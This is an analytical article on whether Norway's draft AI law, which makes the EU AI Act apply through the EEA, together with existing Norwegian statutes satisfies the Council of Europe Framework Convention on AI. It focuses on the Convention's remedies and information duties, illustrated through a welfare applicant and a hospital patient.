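# Norway's plan to meet the Council of Europe AI Convention through its EEA-based AI law

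## The Convention, Norway's signature and the draft AI law

Norway is preparing a law on artificial intelligence, mainly to make the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, apply as Norwegian law. Norway has also signed, but not ratified, a human-rights treaty on AI from the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Can a law written to carry out an EU regulation also fulfil this treaty?

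The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, which drafted the AI law, thinks the law and existing Norwegian legislation can together meet the Convention's requirements. Six legal scholars at the University of Oslo disagree. In their response to the ministry's public consultation, Universitetet i Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), they call the ministry's assessment deficient and argue that ratification would require further changes to Norwegian law.

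### What the Convention requires

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law ("the Convention") is number 225 in the organisation's treaty series. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the first signatories signed it in Vilnius on 5 September. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

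The Convention binds its parties, which are states or the EU. Most of its operative articles begin "Each Party shall" (Council of Europe, 2024). If a recruitment system screens out applicants because of their ethnicity, the employer may well break Norwegian discrimination law but cannot breach the Convention. Once Norway has joined, it can be in breach if its law gives those applicants no effective way to complain.

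The Convention usually requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures. Article 1 accepts legislative, administrative or other measures, scaled to the severity and likelihood of the harm, and expressly allows rules that apply regardless of the technology. This helps the ministry, because a state whose existing rules are good enough doesn't have to pass new ones, and nothing in the Convention requires a statute about AI as such. The argument in Norway is therefore about whether the rules are good enough.

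| Part of the Convention | What each state must do, in outline |
| --- | --- |
| Chapter II, general obligations (Articles 4–5) | Keep the development and use of AI consistent with human-rights obligations; seek to protect democratic institutions, courts and public debate |
| Chapter III, principles (Articles 6–13) | Give effect to dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation |
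| Chapter IV, remedies (Articles 14–15) | Provide remedies for human-rights violations, along with information, a route of complaint and procedural safeguards |
| Chapter V, risk management (Article 16) | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, including monitoring and documentation; assess the need for bans |
| Chapter VI, implementation (Articles 17–22) | Apply the Convention without discrimination; take account of children and people with disabilities; consult the public; promote digital skills |
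| Chapter VII, follow-up (from Article 23) | Report to the other parties; co-operate with them; have an independent national mechanism that oversees compliance |

The Convention's wording is loose in many places. Article 5 requires states only to "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs to ban AI uses it considers incompatible with human rights, but lets the state decide. Chapter IV is more specific about what people must be able to learn and do, and most of the disagreement in Norway concerns that chapter.

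The Convention does not cover national defence. States may also exclude activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law, and most research on systems not yet available for use is exempt. The Convention covers any other activity that has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not list products or sectors.

Within two years of joining the AI Convention, and periodically after that, each party must report to a Conference of the Parties on what it has done to implement it. The conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the text, and can help settle disputes. The AI Convention does not set up a court, and the European Court of Human Rights enforces a different treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, which already binds Norway. So if Norway ratified the AI Convention with a gap in its law,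 the likely consequence under that treaty would be difficult questions from other governments rather than a court judgment.

### Norway's signature and its declaration on private actors

Norway signed the Convention on the first day, alongside eight other states and the EU. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join. It does not have to carry out the treaty's provisions until it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force for it. Norway is therefore not in breach today if its law falls short of the Convention's chapter on remedies.

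Article 3 requires every party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a state can either apply Chapters II to VI in full or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks, as long as these fit the Convention's object and purpose. When it signed, Norway declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to these actors.

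By June 2026, only two other signatories had made declarations, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Ukraine chose the looser option. The EU chose the same option as Norway, but specified that it will apply the chapters to private actors through the AI Act and that other EU law may contribute.

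The EU's declaration gives the ministry some support, since the EU also treats the AI Act as its main instrument for meeting the Convention in the private sector. This support is weaker than it looks, because a declaration records how a party intends to comply without showing that the chosen means are sufficient, and because the EU can also rely on the rest of its own law. Norway's one-sentence declaration commits it to the chapters without mentioning the AI Act or any other instrument.

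This makes the ministry's task harder, because insurers, private hospitals and employers come under the same chapters on remedies and risk management as public agencies. Norwegian rules that apply only to public administration are therefore not enough on their own. Norway could have argued for a lighter regime in the private sector if it had chosen "other appropriate measures". It still could, because Article 3 lets a party amend its declaration at any time.

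### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which either are part of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I) or serve a purpose in a listed sensitive area such as recruitment, education or access to credit (Annex III). The supplier must manage the system's risks, use good training data, document how the system works, design it so that humans can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter disclosure duties, general-purpose models have their own rules, and most other systems have no specific duties. Fines for the worst breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever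 is higher.

The Convention and the AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same words, so they cover the same technology. But the AI Act attaches most of its duties to categories fixed in advance, while the Convention's test is the potential effect on rights, which a system can meet without appearing in either annex. The AI Act is also, in form, a market law. Its stated purpose is to improve the working of the EU's internal market through common rules, although it also aims to protect fundamental rights.

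### How an EU regulation becomes Norwegian law

An EU regulation applies directly in member states. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in the single market through the EEA Agreement, which also covers Iceland and Liechtenstein. An EU regulation becomes part of Norwegian law in four steps, which the ministry explained for the AI Act in a note last updated in December 2024. The note appears on the page *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation.

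**EEA relevance.** The EEA Agreement covers the single market and leaves out fields such as police co-operation, border control and foreign policy, so somebody has to decide whether each new EU act belongs in it. The European Commission did not originally mark its proposal for the AI Act as relevant to the EEA. The EU's member governments did so in their negotiating position of December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group reached the same conclusion in autumn 2023. The ministry accepts this, except for parts of the AI Act that deal with law enforcement.

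The EU and the three EEA states outside it then decide together, in the EEA Joint Committee, to add the act to the Agreement. They can agree on adaptations to the text, and the AI Act needs several. For example, it gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, and applying that in Norway would mean transferring authority to an EU body in which Norway has no vote.

**The Storting's consent.** Article 103 of the EEA Agreement lets a state postpone being bound by an EEA Joint Committee decision until it has met its own constitutional requirements. Norway will make this reservation for the AI Act because adopting it requires new legislation and affects budgets and how the government organises supervision. The decision will bind Norway only after the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, has approved it.

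Under Article 7, Norway must make a regulation part of its law "as such". Norwegian lawmakers may not change it beyond the adaptations in the Joint Committee's decision.

Incorporation matters most for the Convention because the Storting cannot widen an article of the AI Act that turns out to be narrower than its counterpart in the Convention. It has to put anything extra in the AI law's supplementary clauses or in other statutes. The Oslo scholars accept that the AI Act aims at full harmonisation, which means that countries may not set their own rules on what it regulates. But they argue that Norway may still restrict the use of AI in particular sectors or extend the rights of affected persons, the people about whom a system makes or informs a decision. They cite Italy as a country that has used its freedom to add detail, and they criticise the ministry for not examining how much freedom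 Norway has.

The AI Act refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is not part of the EEA Agreement. However, the ministry says the Charter largely matches the European Convention on Human Rights.

### The draft AI law and the 2025 consultation

The ministry published its draft on 30 June 2025. The Norwegian Medical Association (Legeforeningen) explained to its members in *Høring* (2025) that a single clause makes the AI Act apply in Norway by reference, while supplementary provisions cover what the Act leaves to each country. Norway used the same technique for the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.

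The supplementary provisions deal largely with supervision and sanctions. The government had already announced in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, 2025) that the Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom, would be the coordinating supervisor and the contact point for the EU. Other authorities would supervise AI in the fields they already oversee. Supervisors could fine public bodies as well as companies, and could impose daily or similar penalties until an offender complies. The ministry proposed no criminal penalties. The government could also extend the rules to Svalbard and the continental shelf. Nkom (2025) pointed out that without such an extension, offshore operators could use high-risk systems without meeting the safety requirements that apply on land.

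A law in this form is hard to read. Someone who opens it will find a reference to a long EU regulation where Norwegian statutes normally state the rule. The country's national human rights institution, NIM, in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), supported the short form all the same, but gave its unfamiliarity as one reason not to attach criminal penalties, since people might not be able to foresee what would count as an offence. (Nkom was less sure and wanted the ministry to look at criminal penalties again.)

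The consultation ran until 30 September 2025. The ministry listed eight points on which it particularly wanted views: the division of work between supervisors, their independence, the two kinds of financial penalty, time limits for fines, criminal penalties, geographical reach and the Norwegian translation of legal terms. None concerned the Convention. The ministry also asked about ratification, but a reader who relied on the list could easily have missed that question.

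NIM supported ratification, but this does not show that it shared the ministry's view that the AI law is enough. Its three-page reply does not compare the Convention's requirements with the draft. In its one substantive remark on how the two relate, NIM says that the Convention and the European Convention on Human Rights may limit police use of AI even where the AI Act does not apply, which weighs against the ministry's view.

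### The position in December 2026

The Storting has not adopted the AI law, although in March 2025 the ministry was aiming for late summer 2026. The news agency NTB reported the delay on 2 August 2026 in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (Estep, 2026). Karianne Tung, then the responsible minister, told NTB that the ministry had received just under 150 replies to the 2025 consultation and that the government hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. She said progress depended, among other things, on talks with the EU about adaptations and on the AI Act's entry into the EEA Agreement. The earliest realistic year for adoption is therefore 2027, but that date isn't firm.

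The EU has amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert both give 27 July as the day it entered into force. Its most important effect is to delay the duties for high-risk systems, which should have started in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027 in the listed sensitive areas, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys, according to *AI-omnibus* by the Danish business federation Dansk Industri. The amendments also added the ninth banned practice, which covers "nudification" apps and other systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material. That ban takes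 effect in the EU this month.

Tung said in August that the government would consult on these amendments in the autumn. Teige (2026) reports in a newsletter article, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, that the consultation opened on 30 October under a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen. The consultation does not itself change any Norwegian rules.

Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell users when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes. Because of the delay, the AI Act does not yet give people in Norway that protection, although Norwegian companies must comply when their systems are for use in the EU. Tung replied that Norway's technology-neutral rules, such as those on data protection, crime and copyright, still apply to AI. The postponement also affects the Convention, because if Norway adopted the AI law in 2027, kept the EU's dates and ratified straight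 away, it would take on the Convention's obligations before the high-risk rules, a large part of the law meant to meet them, took effect.

Norway is not behind other states in ratifying the Convention. In June 2026, Verdragenbank listed 20 signatories (19 states, including Norway, and the EU), of which only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The Convention was not in force, because that requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries had signed in its own name. Unless more member states signed, the three ratifications would have to come from the fourteen that already had, including Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

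The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, for example, the Convention would enter into force on 1 May. If Norway were among the five, its first report would be due by May 2029, about nine months after the last of the postponed high-risk duties begins to apply in the EU.

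## The ministry's case that no further law is needed

The ministry argued in the consultation paper that Norway could ratify the Convention once it had the AI law. The account below follows a summary of that argument in the response from Universitetet i Oslo, whose six signatories go on to criticise it. Their summary may leave out points that help the ministry, but they quote the consultation paper in places and accept part of its argument.

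### The argument

The ministry found that the Convention contains some specific duties that Norwegian law doesn't meet in every situation. This implies that Norwegian law meets the rest, which is plausible because the Convention lets states keep the measures they already have. Article 14 also starts by requiring remedies only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already do. One such obligation is Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has for decades required Norway to provide an effective remedy to people whose rights under that treaty are violated.

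The ministry named two duties that Norwegian law does not always meet. Article 14(2)(c) requires an effective way for people to complain to the competent authorities. Article 15(2) requires states to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people dealing with an AI system know that it isn't human. The scholars give these two as examples, so the ministry may have found others.

In the ministry's view, the AI law would close both gaps by bringing Articles 85 and 50 of the AI Act into Norwegian law. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a supervisor if they have reason to think someone has breached the Act. Article 50 requires suppliers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Both articles apply to companies as well as public bodies, and neither is limited to high-risk systems. The scholars agree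 that the two articles largely, but not completely, meet these duties. Most of the dispute is therefore about duties the ministry did not single out.

For the public sector, the ministry argued that Articles 14 and 15 would not necessarily require new legislation. It pointed to the Public Administration Act, which governs how Norwegian authorities handle cases, and to sector-specific laws. These rules are technology-neutral, so an authority that makes a decision about someone has the same duties whether or not it used AI. For example, if a municipality uses an AI system to rank applications for nursing-home places, a rejected applicant can normally still see the case documents, get reasons and appeal to a higher body.

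According to the scholars, the ministry claims that the right to complain and the duty to inform follow "largely" and "implicitly" from such rules. This claim is stronger for the right to complain than for the duty to inform. An applicant can appeal without knowing anything about the system. But a municipality could give the facts and the legal rule behind a refusal without mentioning the ranking, and whether that broke the law would depend on how a court read a statute that doesn't mention AI. The scholars object that this leaves people with unclear and unpredictable rights.

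There is some evidence that officials find such general duties hard to apply to AI. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet's *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025), the consultation response of Norway's Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, cites several surveys of public bodies. Staff in state agencies knew terms such as bias and fairness, but knew too little about discrimination law and how to use it to prevent or detect discriminatory AI. The surveys concern a different statute from the one the ministry relied on, but in both cases officials have to work out for themselves how a general rule applies to a new tool.

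The scholars record no similar argument from the ministry about the private sector. The Public Administration Act generally doesn't help someone whom an insurer or employer has turned down, but Norway's declaration applies the same chapters of the Convention to those companies. For them, the ministry's conclusion depends much more on the AI law, and on statutes that the ministry doesn't discuss in the argument the scholars record.

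### What human-rights and privacy law could add

According to the scholars' summary, the ministry cites the Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights when discussing police surveillance, where it says that intrusive methods need a clear basis in statute. Tung, the former minister, pointed to privacy law in August 2026, but NTB reports this as an answer about the delay to the AI law, not about the AI Convention. Someone defending the ministry's conclusion could rely more on human rights and privacy law than the ministry seems to have done.

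The Constitution requires the Norwegian authorities to respect and secure human rights. The Human Rights Act of 1999 makes the European Convention on Human Rights and several UN treaties part of Norwegian law, and gives them precedence over any statute that conflicts with them. Norwegian law therefore already provides a remedy for the worst cases. If a public agency's use of AI violates someone's right to privacy, for example, that person can take the case to a Norwegian court.

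The European Convention on Human Rights binds the state, so it applies to a private insurer only indirectly, through the state's duty to protect people from one another. It has no general rule that people must be told when an AI system has helped decide their case. Ratifying the AI Convention would not add it to Norway's Human Rights Act. Norwegian courts try to read statutes in line with the country's treaty obligations, but an individual would still usually need a Norwegian rule to rely on.

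Privacy law comes closer to supporting the ministry's case. The GDPR has been Norwegian law since 2018 and covers companies as well as public bodies. People can ask whether an organisation holds data about them and what it uses the data for, and can complain to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. If a decision with legal or similarly serious effects is fully automated, they are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. In most cases where the GDPR allows such decisions, they can also contest the decision and have a human review it.

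The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated decisions broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it held that a credit agency's automated score can count as a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. However, the rules generally do not cover decisions made by a caseworker who weighs a system's recommendation first, whereas Article 14 of the AI Convention also covers decisions that an AI system has "substantially informed". The GDPR therefore considerably strengthens the ministry's case in the private sector but does not fully establish it.

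Other general statutes can prohibit harm that the AI Act would allow. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet borrows an example from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, about a system that detects skin cancer better on light skin than on darker skin. The supplier could define the system's purpose as finding cancer in light-skinned patients, or state a lower accuracy for everyone else. The system could then satisfy the AI Act and still discriminate if patients with darker skin got worse care. The ban in Norwegian discrimination law applies regardless of how the supplier describes its product. The example supports the ministry's view that the AI law and older statutes work together, although the Ombud also warns that people often can't tell when an algorithm has discriminated against them.

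NIM, the national human rights institution, says that existing sections of the Penal Code may also apply to people who make deepfakes and spread them against someone's will.

### The EU's parallel approach

The EU has taken a similar position, which is probably the best outside support for the ministry. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) states that the Convention "should be exclusively implemented" in the EU through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. On 11 March 2026, the European Parliament consented to the EU joining the Convention. The member governments approved this on 21 April in a decision whose Polish version is Rada Unii Europejskiej's *Decyzja Rady (UE) 2026/1080* (2026).

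The Commission went through the themes that the Convention and the AI Act share, including risk assessment, transparency, non-discrimination and oversight. On remedies, it said both texts provide for a right to request information, complaints to a competent authority and procedural safeguards. If that is right, Norway will get most of the same protection when it adopts the AI Act.

However, the Commission also had a legal reason to stress the overlap. The EU may conclude a treaty without its member states joining alongside it if the treaty could affect common EU rules. One test is whether EU law already covers the area "to a large extent", and the Commission used the same phrase about the AI Act and the Convention's duties. That much overlap can settle who is entitled to join, but it doesn't show whether EU law meets each duty, which Norway has to know. The EU's choice also remains untested,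 because the Conference of the Parties that would examine it cannot meet until the Convention is in force.

The EU can also draw on more law than Norway can. The Commission cited the GDPR, EU discrimination law, the rules on political advertising and the Digital Services Act. It linked the last of these, which regulates online platforms, to the Convention's protection of democratic processes. Norway has the GDPR, but in 2025 it was still preparing its own law on digital services. The AI Act's rules on police apply in full in the EU, while Norway expects some of them to fall outside the EEA Agreement.

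The EEA Agreement does not include the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which member states must respect whenever they carry out EU law. The ministry says the Charter largely matches the European Convention on Human Rights, which is broadly true on privacy and freedom of expression. The two differ more on remedies. Article 47 of the Charter gives people access to a court or tribunal when someone violates any of their rights under EU law. Article 13 of the European Convention covers only the rights in that treaty, and the body that provides the remedy need not be a court. The Charter also has a free-standing ban on discrimination, whereas Article 14 of the European Convention bans it only in connection with another of the treaty's rights.

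Norwegian law makes up much of this difference. Article 98 of the Constitution contains a general ban on unfair differential treatment, and the ordinary courts can review administrative decisions. The absence of the Charter is therefore a fairly weak objection to the ministry's view. Even in the EU, people rely mainly on the AI Act and the GDPR for specific information about an AI system, so a gap in those two laws would matter about as much in Norway.

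### Who backed ratification

NIM is the ministry's most important supporter in the consultation. It welcomed both the AI law and ratification, and did not ask for further legislation to fulfil the Convention. It also supported the ministry's general choice to follow the AI Act, or be stricter, even where the EEA Agreement may leave Norway free to do otherwise. NIM wants people in Norway to have the same rights as people in the EU, for instance when the police use AI. However, NIM did not check the draft against the Convention, so its support shows only that a body with the relevant expertise saw no obstacle worth raising. It also noted that the Council of Europe and the EU are still working on standards that could become important for interpreting the AI law.

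Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet backed ratification in one sentence of its ten-page response. It also asked for changes to the law, including a ban on real-time remote biometric identification and an explicit statement that public bodies' duty to promote equality covers AI. It did not present any of these changes as necessary for the Convention, so the ministry can fairly count it as a supporter of ratification.

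The rest of the Ombud's response is less favourable to the ministry's case. Its main complaint is that Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets suppliers decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, and so avoid the heaviest duties. This matters for Article 16 of the Convention, on risk management, because those duties are the AI Act's main way of managing risk.

The Ombud also points out that Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, leaves out much of the private sector. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit assessments or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that buys a recruitment system does not have to make this assessment. The supplier must still manage the system's risks, and the GDPR often requires the employer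 to assess the risks to people whose data it uses. It is harder to determine whether these duties together satisfy the convention's Article 16 than the ministry's two examples suggest.

Borgarting lagmannsrett's *Høringsuttalelse* (2025), from the appeal court for the Oslo region, mentions the proposal to ratify without taking a position. The court was concerned that the ministry had not examined how many extra cases the AI law might bring. The replies cited here are too few to show what most respondents thought.

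### The AI law has to apply first

The ministry's argument depends on Articles 85 and 50 applying in Norway, which they do not yet do. The ministry relies on them to fill gaps in Norwegian law on complaints and on telling people that they are dealing with a machine. If Norway ratified the Convention and it entered into force before those articles applied, Norway would be bound by duties that its own government had said it did not fully meet.

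The government can avoid this by waiting to ratify, but it doesn't fully control how long the wait will be, because the AI Act must also be incorporated into the EEA Agreement. The timing of that step still seemed unclear in June 2026, according to a Storting update cited by NTB.

Adopting the law might not be enough either. Article 50 already applies in the EU, so Norway could bring it into effect as soon as the law starts. But a complaint under Article 85 must allege a breach of the AI Act. Until the postponed high-risk duties apply, a rejected job applicant could complain about a banned practice or a chatbot that posed as a human, but not about poor testing or a lack of human oversight of the recruitment system. The applicant also needs a supervisory authority ready to receive the complaint. Teige reports that the ministry, in its consultation paper of October 2026, lists slow progress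 on national supervision among the reasons for the EU's delay, along with late technical standards and guidance.

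## Whether people affected by AI get the information and remedies the Convention requires

The ministry relied on Articles 85 and 50 of the AI Act. According to the response from Universitetet i Oslo, the ministry did not assess whether Article 86, which gives some people a right to an explanation, satisfies the Convention's rules on information.

The six signatories, Lars Arnesen, Øystein Flø Baste, Samson Esayas, Live Sunniva Hjort, Malcolm Langford and Tobias Mahler, think the AI Act does not give affected people the information and remedies the Convention requires. The Act mainly places duties on those who make AI systems or use them professionally. It gives affected people only a few rights, and only for some systems. The Convention's chapter on remedies applies to any system that can significantly affect human rights, whatever its purpose.

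### The two texts compared

| | The Convention | The AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | Any system that can significantly affect human rights | For notice and explanation, only high-risk systems in Annex III; Article 86 also leaves out critical infrastructure |
| Notice that AI is involved | Relevant information about the system and its use, "where appropriate and applicable" (Article 14(2)(a)) | The organisation using the system must tell people that it makes, or helps to make, decisions about them (Article 26(11)) |
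| Explanation | Enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed" (Article 14(2)(b)) | On request, the system's role and the main elements of a decision with legal or similarly serious effects (Article 86) |
| What people can contest | The decision and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself | No right to contest a decision |
| Complaint | An effective possibility to complain to competent authorities (Article 14(2)(c)) | A complaint to a supervisor about a breach of the AI Act (Article 85) |
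| Procedural safeguards | Effective guarantees under existing law when a system significantly affects someone's rights (Article 15(1)) | Human oversight of high-risk systems, but no personal right to a human review |
| Dealing with a machine | States "seek to ensure" that people know, as the context requires (Article 15(2)) | Suppliers must design systems so that people know, unless it is obvious (Article 50) |

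The texts are closest in the last row. The scholars don't explain where they think Article 50 falls short.

The first row matters most, as an example in a recital to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The recital explains why suppliers of systems outside the high-risk group may sometimes need sensitive data to look for bias. It mentions tools that score applications for public permits and licences, where bias can restrict rights or shut certain groups out of public services. If such a tool contributes to a refusal, the applicant has no right to notice under Article 26(11) or to an explanation under Article 86 unless the tool also serves a purpose listed in Annex III.

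The scholars quote paragraph 99 of the Convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), under which the information people receive should be clear and meaningful and give them "an effective ability to use the information" when they exercise their rights in proceedings about the decision. A notice that an agency "uses AI" would hardly meet that standard, but an explanation under Article 86 might if the agency gives enough detail.

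The explanatory report isn't an authoritative interpretation of the Convention, and parts of it help the ministry. Paragraph 99 allows exceptions for security and other important public interests. Under paragraph 101, each state examines whether a given system has a "significant" effect on human rights. Paragraph 102 lets states define when a system has "substantially informed" a decision, as long as the definition fits existing human rights law. Norway could therefore argue that many minor uses of AI fall below the threshold.

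The scholars also write that affected persons must get relevant information, but do not mention that Council of Europe negotiators required states to pass it on to those persons only "where appropriate and applicable". Otherwise, documenting the information and giving it to a body authorised to see it, such as a supervisor, can be enough. This weakens the argument that every gap in Article 86 breaches the Convention.

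The qualification does not defeat the argument, because Article 14(2)(b) requires the information to be sufficient for affected persons to contest the decision, and information they never receive cannot help them do that. The qualification can justify withholding some details, or giving no information in some cases, but it is hard to see how it could justify a rule under which patients, for example, never learn that an AI system significantly shaped a decision about them.

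### A welfare applicant

Suppose Nav, Norway's labour and welfare agency, uses an AI system to estimate whether an applicant for disability benefit can return to work, and a caseworker refuses the benefit after seeing the estimate. Systems for judging entitlement to public benefits are listed in Annex III, point 5(a), as Nav's *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025) acknowledges.

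Under the AI Act, Nav would have to tell the applicant that it is using the system in her case. After the refusal, she could ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. These rights would meet much of what Articles 14(2)(a) and (b) of the Convention require. However, the EU has postponed the duty to tell her, along with other duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027.

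The GDPR adds less, because a caseworker made the decision. The applicant should be able to get the estimate along with her other personal data. She is entitled to an explanation of the system's logic only if the caseworker relied on the estimate so heavily that the decision counts as automated. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that such an explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used and how, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

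The Public Administration Act normally entitles an applicant to Nav to see the documents in her case and to be given reasons for the decision. She can also appeal within Nav and then to the National Insurance Court, an independent appeals body. The statute governing Nav restricts full automation of decisions that depend on discretion and gives people a right to manual review of automated decisions. The explanatory report mentions this sort of safeguard under Article 15.

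The right to appeal strongly supports the ministry's position. If the system's estimate of an applicant's illness was wrong, the appeals body can still grant the benefit without knowing anything about the system, because it decides whether the applicant meets the legal conditions. Appeals work less well if the system underestimates how ill a whole group of people are, because each appeal corrects only one case and people who don't appeal get nothing.

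Finding those people later may be difficult. In a comment on time limits for fines, Nav said that once it has retired a system, it is very hard to identify who was affected by an error, or how many people were. Article 14(2)(a) of the Convention requires states to ensure that the use of such systems is documented. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but an appeal can easily take longer.

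The Patients' and Users' Rights Act does not apply to a claim for disability benefit. Even without it, the applicant would have most of what the Convention requires once the high-risk duties apply. Until then, she depends on general administrative law, which does not clearly require Nav to mention the system. Nav supported the ministry's proposal on ratification and had no further comments.

### When a supplier decides that its system is not high-risk

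The applicant's rights to notice and explanation depend on the system being high-risk, and Article 6(3) lets the supplier make the first assessment of that. In earlier drafts of the AI Act, every system for a listed purpose was high-risk. The final text lets a supplier exempt its system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet calls this exemption a loophole and says suppliers may misclassify systems accidentally or deliberately.

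The Ombud is concerned about undetected discrimination and does not link this concern to the Convention. But the exemption also removes the rights under Articles 26(11) and 86, so an applicant could lose her right to an explanation because of a classification she does not know about.

The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating things like their health, finances or behaviour. Estimating the applicant's ability to work would be profiling, so that system would stay high-risk. A tool that summarises doctors' letters for the caseworker might be exempt, though, and a summary that omits a diagnosis could do as much damage as a bad estimate. The supplier has to document why it considers a system exempt and show this to the authorities on request, and a supervisory authority that disagrees can reclassify the system.

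Nav points out that public bodies may be suppliers under the AI Act. If Nav built the summarising tool, the agency that refuses the benefit would also be the first to decide whether the applicant has a right to an explanation.

### A patient

The scholars use medical AI as their example. Suppose a hospital uses a system that looks for tumours in lung scans. The system misses a tumour, the radiologist agrees with its result, and the hospital sends the patient home. If the system is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, it is high-risk under Annex I.

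The AI Act then requires the supplier to test and document the system, and the hospital to follow the instructions and have competent staff oversee it. It does not require anyone to tell the patient. Articles 26(11) and 86 apply only to systems in Annex III, and Article 50 does not help because the patient never interacts with the system. (Some patients do have these rights, since Annex III includes emergency triage and systems that determine who is entitled to public health services.)

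Under the GDPR, the patient is in much the same position as the welfare applicant. She can probably see the system's result if the hospital stored it, but she is unlikely to have a right to an explanation, because a radiologist made the decision. The Public Administration Act is of little help to her, because its rules on reasons and appeals generally do not apply to clinical decisions. This is a problem for the ministry's argument about the public sector, which relies heavily on the Act.

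Patient-rights law is much more useful. Under the Patients' and Users' Rights Act, patients must get the information they need to understand their condition and what their care involves, including possible risks and side effects, and their consent is valid only if they have it. They can read their own records and complain to the county governor, who supervises health services. Under a separate statute, patients can get compensation for injuries caused by failures in treatment, expressly including technical failures of equipment, without having to prove that anyone was at fault. These rules also cover private hospitals, which matters because Norway has declared that it will apply the Convention's chapters to private actors.

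The patient therefore has better remedies than the scholars' response suggests. The scholars ask the ministry to examine health legislation but do not discuss any themselves. It is unclear whether the hospital has to tell her about the AI system. The Patients' and Users' Rights Act does not mention AI, and doctors don't normally list the software they use. The argument for telling her is stronger if the system has replaced a second radiologist or is known to miss certain tumours, because either would change the risks of her care.

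### Why Article 85 does not fill the gap

Universitetet i Oslo's signatories argue that the right to complain under Article 85, which the ministry might cite as the patient's remedy, does not satisfy Article 14(2)(c) of the Convention for people who fall outside Articles 26(11) and 86. Their reason is that if the AI Act did not require the hospital to tell the patient about the system or explain its role, the hospital did not break the Act by staying silent, and the supervisor has no breach to investigate.

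They are right about what Article 85 can do, but their conclusion is too broad. The Convention requires an effective way to complain to competent authorities, but that doesn't have to be under an AI law. The patient can complain to the county governor about poor care or missing information. If she somehow learned that the hospital had used an AI system, she could also complain under Article 85 that the supplier had tested it badly or that nobody at the hospital was overseeing it.

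Under Article 85 of the AI Act, the supervisor must take a person's complaint into account in its market surveillance, but it does not have to rule on it. The GDPR offers stronger protection because a data protection authority must handle a complaint and tell the person the outcome, and the person can go to court if it fails to do so. Article 85 would mostly let people alert the authorities, and would be of little help to someone who wants a decision reversed or an injury compensated.

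### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU's 2026 amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, leave Article 26 unchanged, so they do not extend the rights in Article 26(11) to patients. They add three paragraphs to Article 6 but keep the exemption in Article 6(3). The summary published with the text lists the postponement, the new bans and simpler paperwork, but no change to complaints or explanations, so a substantial change to Articles 85 or 86 is unlikely.

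The amendments do affect AI in regulated products. Features that only make a product more convenient or efficient no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. A new Article 2(13) also lets the European Commission limit many of the high-risk duties, including those on training data, instructions and human oversight, for certain products where existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties this covers.

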